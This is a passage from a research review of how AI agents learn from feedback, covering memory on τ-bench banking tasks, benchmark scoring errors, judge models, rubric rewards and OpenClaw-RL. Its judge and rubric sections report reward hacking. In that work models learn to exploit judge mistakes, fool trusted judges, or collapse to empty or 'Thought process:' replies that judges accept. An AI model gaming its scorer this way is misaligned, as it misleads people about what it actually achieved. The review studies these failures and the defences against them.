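Without memory, Mistral never solved 84 of the tasks. With verdicts it solved five of these at least once, and with corrections it solved 22. Some of these gains are luck. Without memory, Mistral solved eight of its 13 tasks only once in four attempts, so it would probably have solved a few others with more attempts. A standard extrapolation from the number of tasks it solved once, twice, three times and four times (8 − 1 + 1 − 3) suggests that it would solve about five new tasks in four more rounds without memory, as many as it did with verdicts. The rise from five successes in the first round with verdicts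 to 14 in the last is better evidence that verdicts helped.

Mistral solved 22 tasks, which luck can't easily explain, but it solved 13 of them only once. It solved three of the 22 in the first round, before it could have had any lesson about them.

### What one bit can teach

Suppose the right answer is one of 20 credit cards and the agent doesn't know which. Each failure rules out at most one card, so after three failures the fourth attempt has at most a 1 in 17 chance of being right. With a correction, the agent would learn the right card after the first failure. A pass-or-fail verdict is more useful after a success, because the agent can save what it did and stop experimenting.

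The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a one-bit score. If it opens the right card but forgets a second change that the customer asked for, the episode fails. The instructions for writing a warning tell the agent to name the exact actions it took and label them "verified wrong", although the verdict shows only that something in the episode was wrong. The agent may then avoid the right card. Still, unlike GRPO, a memory can let the agent learn something even when every attempt fails.

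The hold rates are consistent with this. Mistral's hold rate was 61% in the control, because even an agent without memory keeps succeeding on easy tasks. Verdicts raised it to 88%, though that figure is based on only 26 successes. Corrections raised it only to 65%, partly because they let the agent attempt harder tasks. With corrections, Mistral repeated 13 of 23 successes on tasks that the control never solved and 15 of 20 on the others. Corrections raised Sonnet 5's hold rate more, from 70% to 83%.

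Outside a benchmark, an employee would have to work out the right answer for each correction. Mistral failed in 322 of its 388 episodes in that condition, so at the 10 minutes per episode assumed earlier for a review, the corrections would take about 54 hours.

### A reliability measure that hides learning

τ-bench usually reports pass^k, the probability that k attempts drawn at random from a task's four all succeeded. Take a task on which the agent fails once, learns the rule and then succeeds three times. Three of the four attempts succeeded, so pass^1 is 0.75. Three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5, and one of the four possible triples does, so pass^3 is 0.25. But pass^4 is 0, exactly as if the agent had never solved the task.

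Four of the 22 tasks that Mistral gained through corrections have this pattern. All three Mistral conditions score 3.1% on pass^4, or three tasks each, although they ended with seven, 14 and 23 successes in the final round. A task with even one failure doesn't count toward pass^4, so the metric excludes any task the agent learned to do after failing it.

The measure also ignores the order of the attempts. An agent that succeeds three times and then forgets gets the same score as one that fails once and then learns. Counting successes by round and reporting the hold rate distinguishes the two agents.

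### Rules or stored answers?

The agent saw the same 97 tasks four times, so Spark may have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the customer's hidden goal never enters the memory and that the simulated customer behaves differently each time. The agent therefore has to recognise from a new conversation that a rule applies.

They also argue that rules written by one model work for another. Mistral's success rate was 28.9% when it read Sonnet 5's finished memory without adding to it, compared with 17.0% when it built its own. Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's memory. On tasks that the model reading the memory had never solved alone but the model that wrote it had, each reader succeeded in just under a third of its attempts. For Sonnet 5, however, that means nine successes in 28 attempts on seven tasks, and four of the nine came from one task.

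The first reply is partly convincing, but the second is weak, because both models faced the same 97 tasks and an answer key can help any model that reads it. Earlier research did find that one model's memory can make another perform worse, because it contains the first model's habits along with facts about the task. But rules that copy the correct action word for word are unlikely to contain such habits, so they should transfer even if they were only stored answers.

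The first-round results also suggest that the rules were narrow. By the time the agent reached the last tasks in that round, Spark contained lessons from most of the others. Yet Mistral with corrections solved only nine tasks in the round against the control's six, and Sonnet 5 solved 26 against 22. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Tablan and colleagues think they are small because each banking task depends on its own decisive rule, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test new kinds of task. Stored answers could still help a bank where the same problems recur, until a policy changes.

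### When the database check is wrong

The verdicts and corrections in this experiment always agreed with the benchmark's answer key. Real feedback can be late, missing or wrong. Tablan and colleagues leave that problem to other parts of Spark, such as a ranking that favours lessons with a good record.

Wrong feedback could do lasting damage here. After a success, the agent saves a "verified rule", and its instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken that rule later. This stops the agent from mistakenly overriding good rules, but it would also stop it from correcting bad ones. A single failure wrongly scored as a success can therefore leave a bad rule in memory that the agent keeps following, whereas weight training needs many episodes, so occasional random errors partly average out.

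Published audits have found many mistakes in the answer keys of other τ-bench domains. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. Some of the discarded answer keys require flight cancellations that the policy forbids. *SABER* (2025) found retail tasks in which the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file.

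If a banking answer key had an error like these, the learning experiment wouldn't reveal it. The agent would learn the wrong action from the correction, and repeating that action would then pass the check, so the mistake would count toward the measured gain.

Comparing databases also can't distinguish a correct refusal from no work at all. If a customer asks for a refund after the return window has closed, the agent should refuse, but an agent that crashes before replying leaves the same records. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The problem is still present in τ²-bench, a later version, where the correct solution to 24 airline tasks changes nothing in the database and doing nothing earns full marks on 23 of them, according to *Veritas* (2026).

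Some tasks therefore also require certain text in the agent's messages, which creates false negatives. In a case from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), the agent took all five expected actions, left the database in the right state, and correctly told the customer that two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, or $708 together. The episode failed the check because the agent's messages didn't contain the required text, "1628".

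Comparing the entire database also lets a defect in one tool affect the verdict on every task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that a defect in the cancellation tool exposed all 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench to this problem, though that doesn't mean any verdict was wrong. The same audit found a more basic fault in MedAgentBench, a clinical benchmark, where a tool reports a change it never makes and the scorer treats the report as evidence, an error that reading the database itself would catch.

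How often such checks are wrong depends on the benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed episodes that benchmarks had marked as failures. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer applications, 10 of 57 failures were caused by a fault in the check or the task, compared with none of 24 in WorkArena.

Most of these audits concern the older domains. Sierra has since added users' corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and EvalScope's *tau3 bench* lists more than 75 fixes, some in banking. Tablan and colleagues used a recent version, so their tasks may well be cleaner than the original airline tasks, but neither set of corrections gives an error rate for the banking domain.

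### Separating learning from ability

The banking experiment also has some ordinary weaknesses. Each condition ran only once, so the reported intervals don't cover chance variation between runs. Only Mistral learned from verdicts. The company had an interest in a good result, though it has released the data and test software. The control had no memory, so the experiment can't show whether Spark works better than a plain file of notes.

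Comparing how well two agents learn also requires a fair measure. Corrections multiplied Mistral's success rate by 2.6 and Sonnet 5's by only 1.6, but Mistral started much lower. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each agent twice on the same sequence of problems, once with its earlier experience and once from a fresh start each time. The difference in average score is the gain. To compare agents, they divide it by the room for improvement:

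normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

With a maximum score of 1, Mistral's normalised gain from corrections is (0.170 − 0.064)/(1 − 0.064), or 11%, and Sonnet 5's is (0.397 − 0.248)/(1 − 0.248), or 20%. By this measure, Sonnet 5, the stronger model, learned more from corrections. Mistral's normalised gain from verdicts is 4%.

Asawa and colleagues wrote new tasks in six fields, each with a hidden regularity that a fresh agent can't know. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the tables' names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

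The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, had a normalised gain of 25.4%. When each model kept its own notepad, GPT-5.4 performed better overall (8.0% against 3.5%, relative to GPT-5.4 without memory), but Sonnet 4.6 learned more, with a gain of 18.2% against 7.8%.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, plain context gained 20.1% and beat both the notepad and ACE, which maintains a playbook and gained 8.6%. But it effectively tied with Mem0, which extracts and retrieves separate memories and gained 20.2%. The benchmark didn't test weight updates. Its sequences contain only tens of problems, so plain context may do worse over months of work.

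On the database task, much of the gain came from the fresh agent often scoring zero, while the experienced agent improved little. To see what kind of learning had occurred, the researchers also measured gain separately on the first problem after each change in the environment, where only older knowledge can help, and on the problems that followed. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context showed almost no gain on the first problem after a change, so they were mostly adapting to recent problems.

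Whether a benchmark can detect learning depends on how its tasks relate to one another. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) built sequences in which later tasks deliberately reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and compared them with ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee such reuse. The ordinary sequences barely separated good memory designs from bad ones, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. The banking tasks are more like the ordinary sequences, which may be why lessons from one task helped so little with the others.

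### Storing scored steps instead of rules

The memory method that Li and colleagues call JitRL, described earlier, stores numbers where Spark stores rules. The number saved with a step is its own score plus those of the later steps, with distant steps counting for less. The software then uses each action's advantage over the average past result to adjust the model's preference for it:

adjusted preference = original preference + β × advantage

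Here β sets how strongly past experience changes the agent's preferences. In one task, the agent had to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. Its initial preference was 0.90 for the "Catalog" link and 0.70 for "Marketing". Past episodes had gone better through "Marketing", so the adjustment lowered "Catalog" to 0.40 and raised "Marketing" to 1.40. On that site, Li and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 52.3% of attempts with adjusted preferences, compared with 48.4% when the same records were added to the prompt as text.

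Li and colleagues also let the agent retrieve experience only from other tasks, a test that the banking experiment lacks. Success rose from 23.4% to 37.0% on a shopping site and from 36.4% to 55.0% on a forum, but only from 37.3% to 38.7% on GitLab, a site for managing code. Tasks on one website share menus and page layouts, so experience is more likely to carry over between them than between banking tasks that each depend on a different policy.

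The drawback is that the memory is harder to inspect. A bank employee can compare a when-then rule with the policy it is supposed to follow, but she can do little to check a stored value of 0.6 for clicking a link.

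## Judge models and rubrics as scorers

The bank's program could score each episode because somebody had worked out the correct final state in advance. For many tasks nobody has done this, and for some it would be impossible. If the shop's manager asks an agent to turn last month's refunds into a clear presentation, thousands of files might satisfy her. A judge model can still score the result by comparing the request with the record of what the agent did.

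### Judging computer use from screenshots

An agent that works in desktop software looks at a screenshot, clicks or types, and gets a new screenshot. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning of Computer-Use Agents for Environment Adaptation*, trained such agents on the verdicts of a judge called CUAJudge. If the task is to make the title on slide 3 bold and save the file, the judge first lists the requirements: the right slide, a bold title, and a saved file. It then selects the relevant screenshots and must identify the screenshot and action that support its verdict on each requirement. It also gets a summary of what changed on the computer, which might show that the agent never saved the file. Finally, it returns 1 or 0, which GRPO uses as the score.

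The tasks are also generated automatically. The agent explores the software and looks through documents, emails and slides collected from the web, and GPT-5 turns records of this into 256 tasks per round. After each round, GPT-5 writes harder versions of the tasks the agent usually solves, new variants of those it sometimes solves, and smaller pieces of those it rarely solves. Human reviewers checked 144 of the tasks and found 94% valid.

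People also reviewed 288 training episodes and agreed with 93.7% of the judge's verdicts. The detailed figures imply a J of about 0.87. Agreement was 96.6%, 89.1% and 95.6% in the three successive training rounds, so it didn't show the steady decline that a spreading exploit would cause. But with only 96 episodes per round, the review could easily have missed a rare exploit.

The judge did worse on 1,444 published episodes by four other agents, where Xue and colleagues compared its verdicts with the results of OSWorld's human-written rules. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the precision, recall and agreement they report.

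| Agent | Judge agrees with rules | Accepted episodes that succeeded | Agent's success rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 82.1% | 42% | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0% | 74.8% | 30% | 0.74 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 87.5% | 66.2% | 19% | 0.62 |
| o3 | 89.4% | 42.1% | 9% | 0.43 |

Agreement was highest on o3's episodes, but these were the ones the judge scored worst. It missed half of o3's successes, and most of the episodes it accepted were failures. Since o3 succeeded only about 9% of the time, a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the rules 91% of the time. Agreement is therefore a poor way to choose a judge for a weak agent. Adjusting the difficulty of the tasks helps, and in the 288 reviewed training episodes the agent succeeded a little over half the time. (Some disagreements may be the rules' fault, since OSWorld's own checks contain errors.)

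### What the agents learned and kept

Xue and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter agent, separately on six applications. They tested it with the benchmarks' own rules, so an agent that had only learned to fool the judge would have shown no gain.

| Application used for training | Success there, before and after | Average on the other five, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impress (slides) | 31.1% → 40.7% | 16.2% → 19.3% |
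| Calc (spreadsheets) | 6.5% → 9.0% | 21.1% → 22.4% |
| Writer (documents) | 10.8% → 15.6% | 20.2% → 23.4% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 35.5% → 57.8% | 15.3% → 17.7% |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 10.8% → 28.0% | 20.2% → 22.2% |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 17.2% → 24.2% | 18.9% → 24.2% |

The agent improved in every application it trained on, and its average on the other five never fell. However, some of the tests are small. The Thunderbird scores are consistent with a test of 15 tasks run three times, which would make the gain 10 extra successes in 45 attempts.

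Fresh tasks made a large difference. An agent that trained on the first round's tasks throughout ended at 32.6% on Impress instead of 40.7%.

Retention was weaker when one agent learned several applications in turn. Its Impress score was 40.7% after training on Impress, then fell to 36.7% after training on KAlgebra and 33.9% after training on Calc. By then the agent had lost about 70% of its gain on Impress, and its Calc score was 6.6%, almost exactly where it started. Xue and colleagues emphasise that its average over all six applications rose from 18.7% to 24.7%, but 2.6 of those 6 points came from Thunderbird, on which it never trained.

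They also found that only about 20% of the parameters changed by more than 0.00001 during training. They suggest that this helps explain why the agents kept their other skills, but they didn't compare these agents with others whose training changed more parameters.

### Training the judge along with the agent

To avoid penalising every step of a failed episode equally, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, have a judge rate each step as well, and they train the judge while they train the agent. The judge rates a step three times, each time giving +1 or −1, and the step's reward is:

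step reward = outcome + average rating

The outcome is +1 for a successful episode and −1 for a failure. Suppose the agent opens the right order but later refunds the wrong amount, so the outcome is −1. If the judge rates the first step +1, +1 and −1, the average rating is 0.33, and the step gets −1 + 0.33 = −0.67. If all three ratings of the refund step are −1, that step gets −2, so training discourages the wrong refund more than the useful step of opening the order. The software then compares each step with the same-numbered steps in other attempts at the task.

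The judge's reward for a rating is the rating multiplied by the step reward. In the example, the first step's −1 rating earns +0.67 and each +1 rating earns −0.67. The average rating can never outweigh the outcome, so the judge is trained to rate steps positively in successful episodes and negatively in failed ones. This training signal is misleading for good steps in failed episodes, although over many episodes good steps should lead to success more often than bad ones.

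On the OSWorld tasks used for training, an 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 40.4% to 48.3% with a fixed judge, to 49.6% when the judge also learned, and to 52.1% when the software also adjusted task difficulty. On two kinds of task left out of training, the full method raised success from 16.1% to 21.3%. The judge's accuracy on individual steps rose from 86.0% to 91.3%, but the correct labels for that test came from a stronger model, not people. Its accuracy in predicting the outcome from its step ratings was still only 60.4%, up from 55.2%.

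Wang and colleagues trained an agent on only the trained judge's step ratings, and it did better than one trained on outcomes scored by human-written scripts. But the judge had learned from those outcomes, so producing it still required the scripts. The judge also scored every step, while the scripts scored only whole episodes, which could explain the agent's advantage even if the judge's scores were less accurate. A test on new software for which nobody had written scripts would show whether a company could do without them.

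### Turning criteria into a score

A rubric breaks a vague question, such as whether a reply was good, into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. In the simplest version, each criterion has a weight, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all of them. The shop might score two replies about the cracked lamp like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
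|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds exactly $40 | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Says when the money will arrive | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Promises nothing outside the policy | 2 | Met | Met |
| Apologises for the damage | 1 | Met | Met |
| **Score** | **10** | **0.8** | **0.5** |

Reply B earns half marks although the customer doesn't get the right refund. If all eight attempts at a request get the refund wrong, GRPO will reinforce the ones that apologise, and the agent may learn to apologise while still getting the refund wrong. The shop could prevent this by scoring any reply with the wrong refund zero, but then all eight attempts would tie and the agent would learn nothing from them.

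Gunjal and colleagues used such scores for reinforcement learning in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which aimed to extend the method to fields without checkable answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rubric quality affected the result. Models scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when their training rubrics drew on a reference answer, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without one.

A rubric score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria omit something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., 2026; also summarised by Gupta and Joshi) reports both problems. Measured against the verdicts of a panel of leading models, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet medical criteria and 19.8% of unmet science criteria. It also rejected 6.8% of met medical criteria and 4.4% of met science criteria, so J was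 0.83 for medicine and 0.76 for science. Among the medical criteria for which the model newly earned credit, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. This suggests that the model was increasingly learning what the judge would mistakenly accept, whereas random errors would only have slowed training a little.

A strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, judges comparing answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The model had apparently learned to meet the rubric's criteria while getting worse on qualities the rubric left out, and a more accurate judge can't fix that.

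How soon a model exploits a judge depends partly on how easily it can find the judge's weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with eight biases planted in judges. Models exploited six of the eight, after 68 to 478 training steps. A separate auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six exploited runs.

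### From comments to criteria

The written feedback that accompanies a rubric score can be more useful than the score itself. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, Gallego (2026) gave an agent writing tasks with rubrics that it couldn't see. After each task, a judge model compared the text with the rubric and explained what was missing, and the agent saved a general lesson in a file. For example, if the judge objected that the second paragraph didn't mix the senses, the agent might save a recommendation to use "colors that sound, sounds that taste".

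Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 12 tasks of different kinds in random order. On the last tasks of each kind, it averaged 0.78 with feedback and memory and 0.52 with neither. In shorter sequences, agents with memory matched a method that critiques and rewrites every draft after two rounds of feedback, and Sonnet 4.5 did so at a much lower cost per task. The samples are small, and a judge model both gave the feedback and scored the results. The agent was in effect reconstructing the hidden rubric. This helps if the rubric describes what users want, but the experiment doesn't test whether readers preferred the texts.

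*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the criteria from people's comments. A person watches an episode and comments, for example, that the agent kept clicking a disabled button. A language model splits the comment into separate points and links each to what the agent did. Another groups similar points into a criterion, with examples of good and bad behaviour. A judge can then mark new episodes as good, bad or not applicable on each criterion.

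Zhu and colleagues choose among sets of criteria by measuring coverage, the share of points in people's comments that match one of the judge's verdicts, and redundancy, the share of verdicts that match no comment. If a customer makes two points and the judge gives four verdicts, one of which matches a point, coverage is 50% and redundancy is 75%. A redundant verdict may still be correct, since people rarely comment on everything. Coverage levelled off at between six and ten criteria. The best sets covered 88% of the points on two collections of web tasks, but only 60% on a varied collection of social conversations. Removing the examples of good and bad behaviour lowered coverage by as much as 30% on one dataset.

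The criteria also helped an agent improve at a puzzle game in which players change the rules by moving words around. In each of three stages, people commented on 18 episodes from six of the game's 40 tasks. A model then rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its scores on the resulting criteria. The agent's success rate across all 40 tasks rose by about 20%, although the rewrites did not optimise for success rate directly. Performance dipped in the last stage, when the agent began to overthink. The 54 comments took under five minutes each, or less than four and a half hours in total.

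Zhu and colleagues also had people check samples of the process. These reviewers found 92% of the judge's sampled verdicts fully correct, but didn't check the step that groups the points into criteria.

### Judges that accept a colon

Zhu's reviewers checked verdicts on ordinary episodes, where good results can hide a serious weakness. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges ten responses that contained no answer, such as a blank space, a colon, or the words "Thought process:". Each judge also received the question and the correct answer. The table averages the results over five sets of questions. It measures agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two sets of verdicts are identical.

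| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary answers | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people almost equally often, but Qwen accepted more than four times as many empty responses. Testing a judge on ordinary answers reveals little about this flaw, because they rarely include empty responses such as a single colon. Claude 4 Sonnet, which isn't in the table because it had no kappa score, accepted a single blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics set.

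Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of them became "Thought Process:". The judge accepted that phrase between 67% and 91% of the time, depending on the questions, so a model that solved half the problems would score higher by writing the phrase instead. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports similar collapses in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly to empty responses.

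A judge can also become less reliable as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing.

#### Making judges harder to fool

Zhao and colleagues trained a more robust judge, Master-RM, by adding 20,000 examples of wrong answers to an existing training set of 160,000. Each added example contained only the first sentence of an answer, such as a promise to solve the problem by finding the mode and median. As the table shows, the judge then rejected nearly all the empty responses without losing its agreement with people. But they didn't use Master-RM to train another model, which might have exposed a different weakness.

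In *AdvJudge-Zero*, training the judge on known tricks reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that occurred without it across two datasets. A new search still found tricks that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so judges need retraining as new tricks appear.

Showing the judge only the response and the correct answer, without the question, also helped on mathematics. The share of empty responses that Qwen2.5 72B accepted fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on one set of math problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. The method is little help in judging computer use, where there is often no reference answer and the judge needs the request to know what the agent was supposed to do.

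Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed results. Acceptance fell from 66.8% to 50.9% with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% with the 7-billion-parameter one. A judge tends to make the same mistakes across repeated verdicts.

Different judges also make many of the same mistakes. If nine judges were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), another study in Gupta and Joshi's review, found that the verdicts of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Smarter ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap.

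Shared weaknesses also make it risky to check a trained model with a second judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before answering also learned to fool a separate, trusted judge. One achieved an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark this way. A company that tests its agent with another judge from the same family could easily mistake high scores for real progress.

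### When the model's own answers provide the score

Some methods use no separate judge. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) treats the most common answer in a group of attempts as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. This works if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong answer.

The lamp request shows how majority voting can fail. Of the eight attempts, five refused the refund, two refunded $40 and one refunded $130. The majority answer is to refuse, so each refusal gets an advantage of +0.77 and each correct refund gets −1.29. Training makes refusals more common, which widens the majority in the next vote. Once all eight attempts refuse, the score is perfect and learning stops.

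Wrong answers to mathematics problems are usually more varied, so few of them match even a wrong majority answer. In one *TTRL* experiment, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at first, but 92% of the scores given to individual attempts were correct. Even so, whenever the majority answer is wrong, every attempt that earns a reward is wrong too.

The method can still help a great deal on small problem sets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on a 2024 mathematics competition, though it may have seen some of the problems before. The method works less well in longer training on larger problem sets. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several scores that come only from the model itself. Training eventually collapsed with every one of them, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct scores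 fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average score kept rising.

The damage may not show in the average success rate for a while. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%, although their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The models had become more consistent on problems they could already solve but no longer found the occasional right answer to others. An agent that is supposed to keep learning builds new skills from those occasional successes.

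A small amount of outside checking prevents much of this. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the majority answer counts only if a program can verify a formal proof of it, and models trained this way did about as well as models trained with the correct answers (35.40 against 35.56 on average for one model). *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when those problems were carefully chosen, but not when the same number were chosen at random.

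## OpenClaw-RL: scoring each action from the reply that follows

People already check much of an agent's work as they use it, and they often say when something is wrong. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses those replies as training data. It trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own device, while the person keeps working.

Almost everything an agent does has a visible result. A user answers its message, a command returns some output, or a click brings up a new screen. Agents already use these results to choose their next action, but Wang and colleagues point out that the results also contain two kinds of information about the previous action. A user who replies "Thanks, that's right" is telling the agent how well it did, and one who replies "You should have checked the file first" is also telling it what to do instead.

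### Turning the reply into a score

Suppose the shop's manager asks the agent to add a line about gift cards to the returns policy. The agent overwrites the policy file with only that line, erasing the old policy. She replies, "You should have checked the file first."

A judge model reads the agent's response and her reply, then labels the response good (+1), bad (−1) or neutral (0). The software can ask the judge several times and take the majority, so votes of −1, −1 and 0 give a score of −1. (Wang and colleagues list three votes for agents that work from screenshots and only one in the other settings.)

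That score becomes the advantage of every token in the response. GRPO would need to compare it with the scores of other responses to the same request, but the manager asks only once, so there is only one response. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability below 0.8 times or above 1.28 times its earlier value in one update.

Without a group for comparison, the score depends heavily on who is replying. If the manager is hard to please and nine responses in ten get −1, training makes most of what the agent writes less likely, including the good parts. In the example, the agent chose the right file name but should not have overwritten the file, and both choices get −1.

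### Turning the reply into a hint

The second method, on-policy distillation, uses the content of her reply. If the judge finds anything in the reply that would have improved the response, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Read the existing file before editing it, and keep its contents." Otherwise, the method skips the response. When the judge votes several times, the first version of the method keeps the longest hint, on the assumption that it is the most informative.

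The software then adds the hint to the manager's original request and runs the same model on it. The model doesn't write a new response. Instead, the software measures how likely each token of the old response would have been if the model had seen the hint. The advantage of a token is:

advantage = log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without it)

With made-up probabilities, three tokens from the response might come out like this:

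| Token in the response | Without the hint | With the hint | Advantage from the hint | After adding the score of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "write" (the command) | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −2.39 |
| "returns" (the file name) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −1.00 |
| "gift" (in the new line) | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 | −0.82 |

Most of the penalty from the hint falls on the command. The last column shows the combined method, which adds the two advantages with equal weight. This method still discourages the file name and the new line, but much less than the command.

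In this version, training can lower the probability of "write" but can't directly raise that of "read", because "read" isn't in the response. A later revision of the paper also compares other tokens the model gave a high probability at each point, so training can raise the probability of "read" too. The revised method chooses the hint that changes the model's list of likely tokens least, and limits how much any one token can contribute. In a test without that limit, responses kept getting longer until half of them were cut off, compared with a fifth with the limit.

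The method doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher, but the model must know how to follow the hint. If it would overwrite the file even after reading "keep its contents", the hint barely changes the probabilities and the model learns little. The comparison also keeps the earlier part of the response fixed. Once the model has written the command to overwrite the file, the text that follows may look reasonable even with the hint, so most of the correction has to come at the command itself.

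### Training while the agent works

OpenClaw-RL has four components that run independently: the environment where the agent acts, a server that runs the model, the judge, and the trainer. For a personal assistant, the environment is the user's device. The agent can answer the user's next request while the judge is still scoring its previous response and the trainer is updating the weights. The new weights then go to the server without interrupting its work.

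The software also separates the agent's main responses from side work, such as organising its memory, and trains only on the main responses. Each new request in a conversation includes the reaction to the previous response, so the judge can score that response as soon as it has read the reaction. Feedback therefore comes much sooner than with a weekly review, although a response with no reply can't be scored this way.

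### Experiments with simulated users

Wang and colleagues simulated all the users in their experiments. In the first version, a language model played a student who wanted help with school mathematics problems but didn't want the answers to look AI-written. A simulated teacher wanted specific, friendly comments on the homework. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B and trained after every 16 samples.

The language model that played the user also rated how well the agent's first answer to each problem fitted the user's preference. The table gives the average rating over 36 problems, which was 0.17 before training.

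| Training signal | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The examples clearly show the change in style. One early answer set out the sums in separate steps, with the result in bold. After training, the agent explained the same problem in a plain paragraph. The teacher's comments went from "Correct. Well done!" to several sentences about what the student had done right.

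Hints clearly helped here, probably because a single score can't separate the formatting the student disliked from the arithmetic around it. But the ratings measured style, not correctness, and they came from the same model that supplied the complaints, so an agent that had learned that model's particular preferences would get high ratings and few complaints.

The later revision measures how many sessions the agent needs before it meets the simulated users' preferences. In joint training, the agent needed an average of 10.3 sessions with both signals, 14.1 with scores only and 29.7 with hints only. Scores alone worked better than hints alone, the reverse of the earlier result after 16 updates, but the combination worked best both times. Hints are available for fewer responses, which may explain why they take longer to have an effect.

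With separate training, the combined method took 15.0 sessions, almost the same as the memory methods in the comparison (15.1). For a single user with a few stable preferences, a stored note may therefore work as well as a weight update.

The simulated student's goal is also unclear. The paper describes a student trying to hide the use of AI, but the prompt in the revised appendix tells the student to ask for a full explanation and not to ask the agent to hide its help.

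### Learning from real conversations

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tried a similar method on real users' messages. They extracted about 50,000 responses, each with the message that followed, from 14,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their method gives the model the user's next message itself instead of a hint written by a judge, and training moves the original model's probabilities towards those of the model given that message.

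In one example from OpenClaw-RL, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user complains that only yes or no was allowed. Given the complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words, so training discourages them.

Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark measures, but only by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat, and lost 1.2 points on a set of difficult mathematics and coding tasks. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained at most 1.8 points on any measure.

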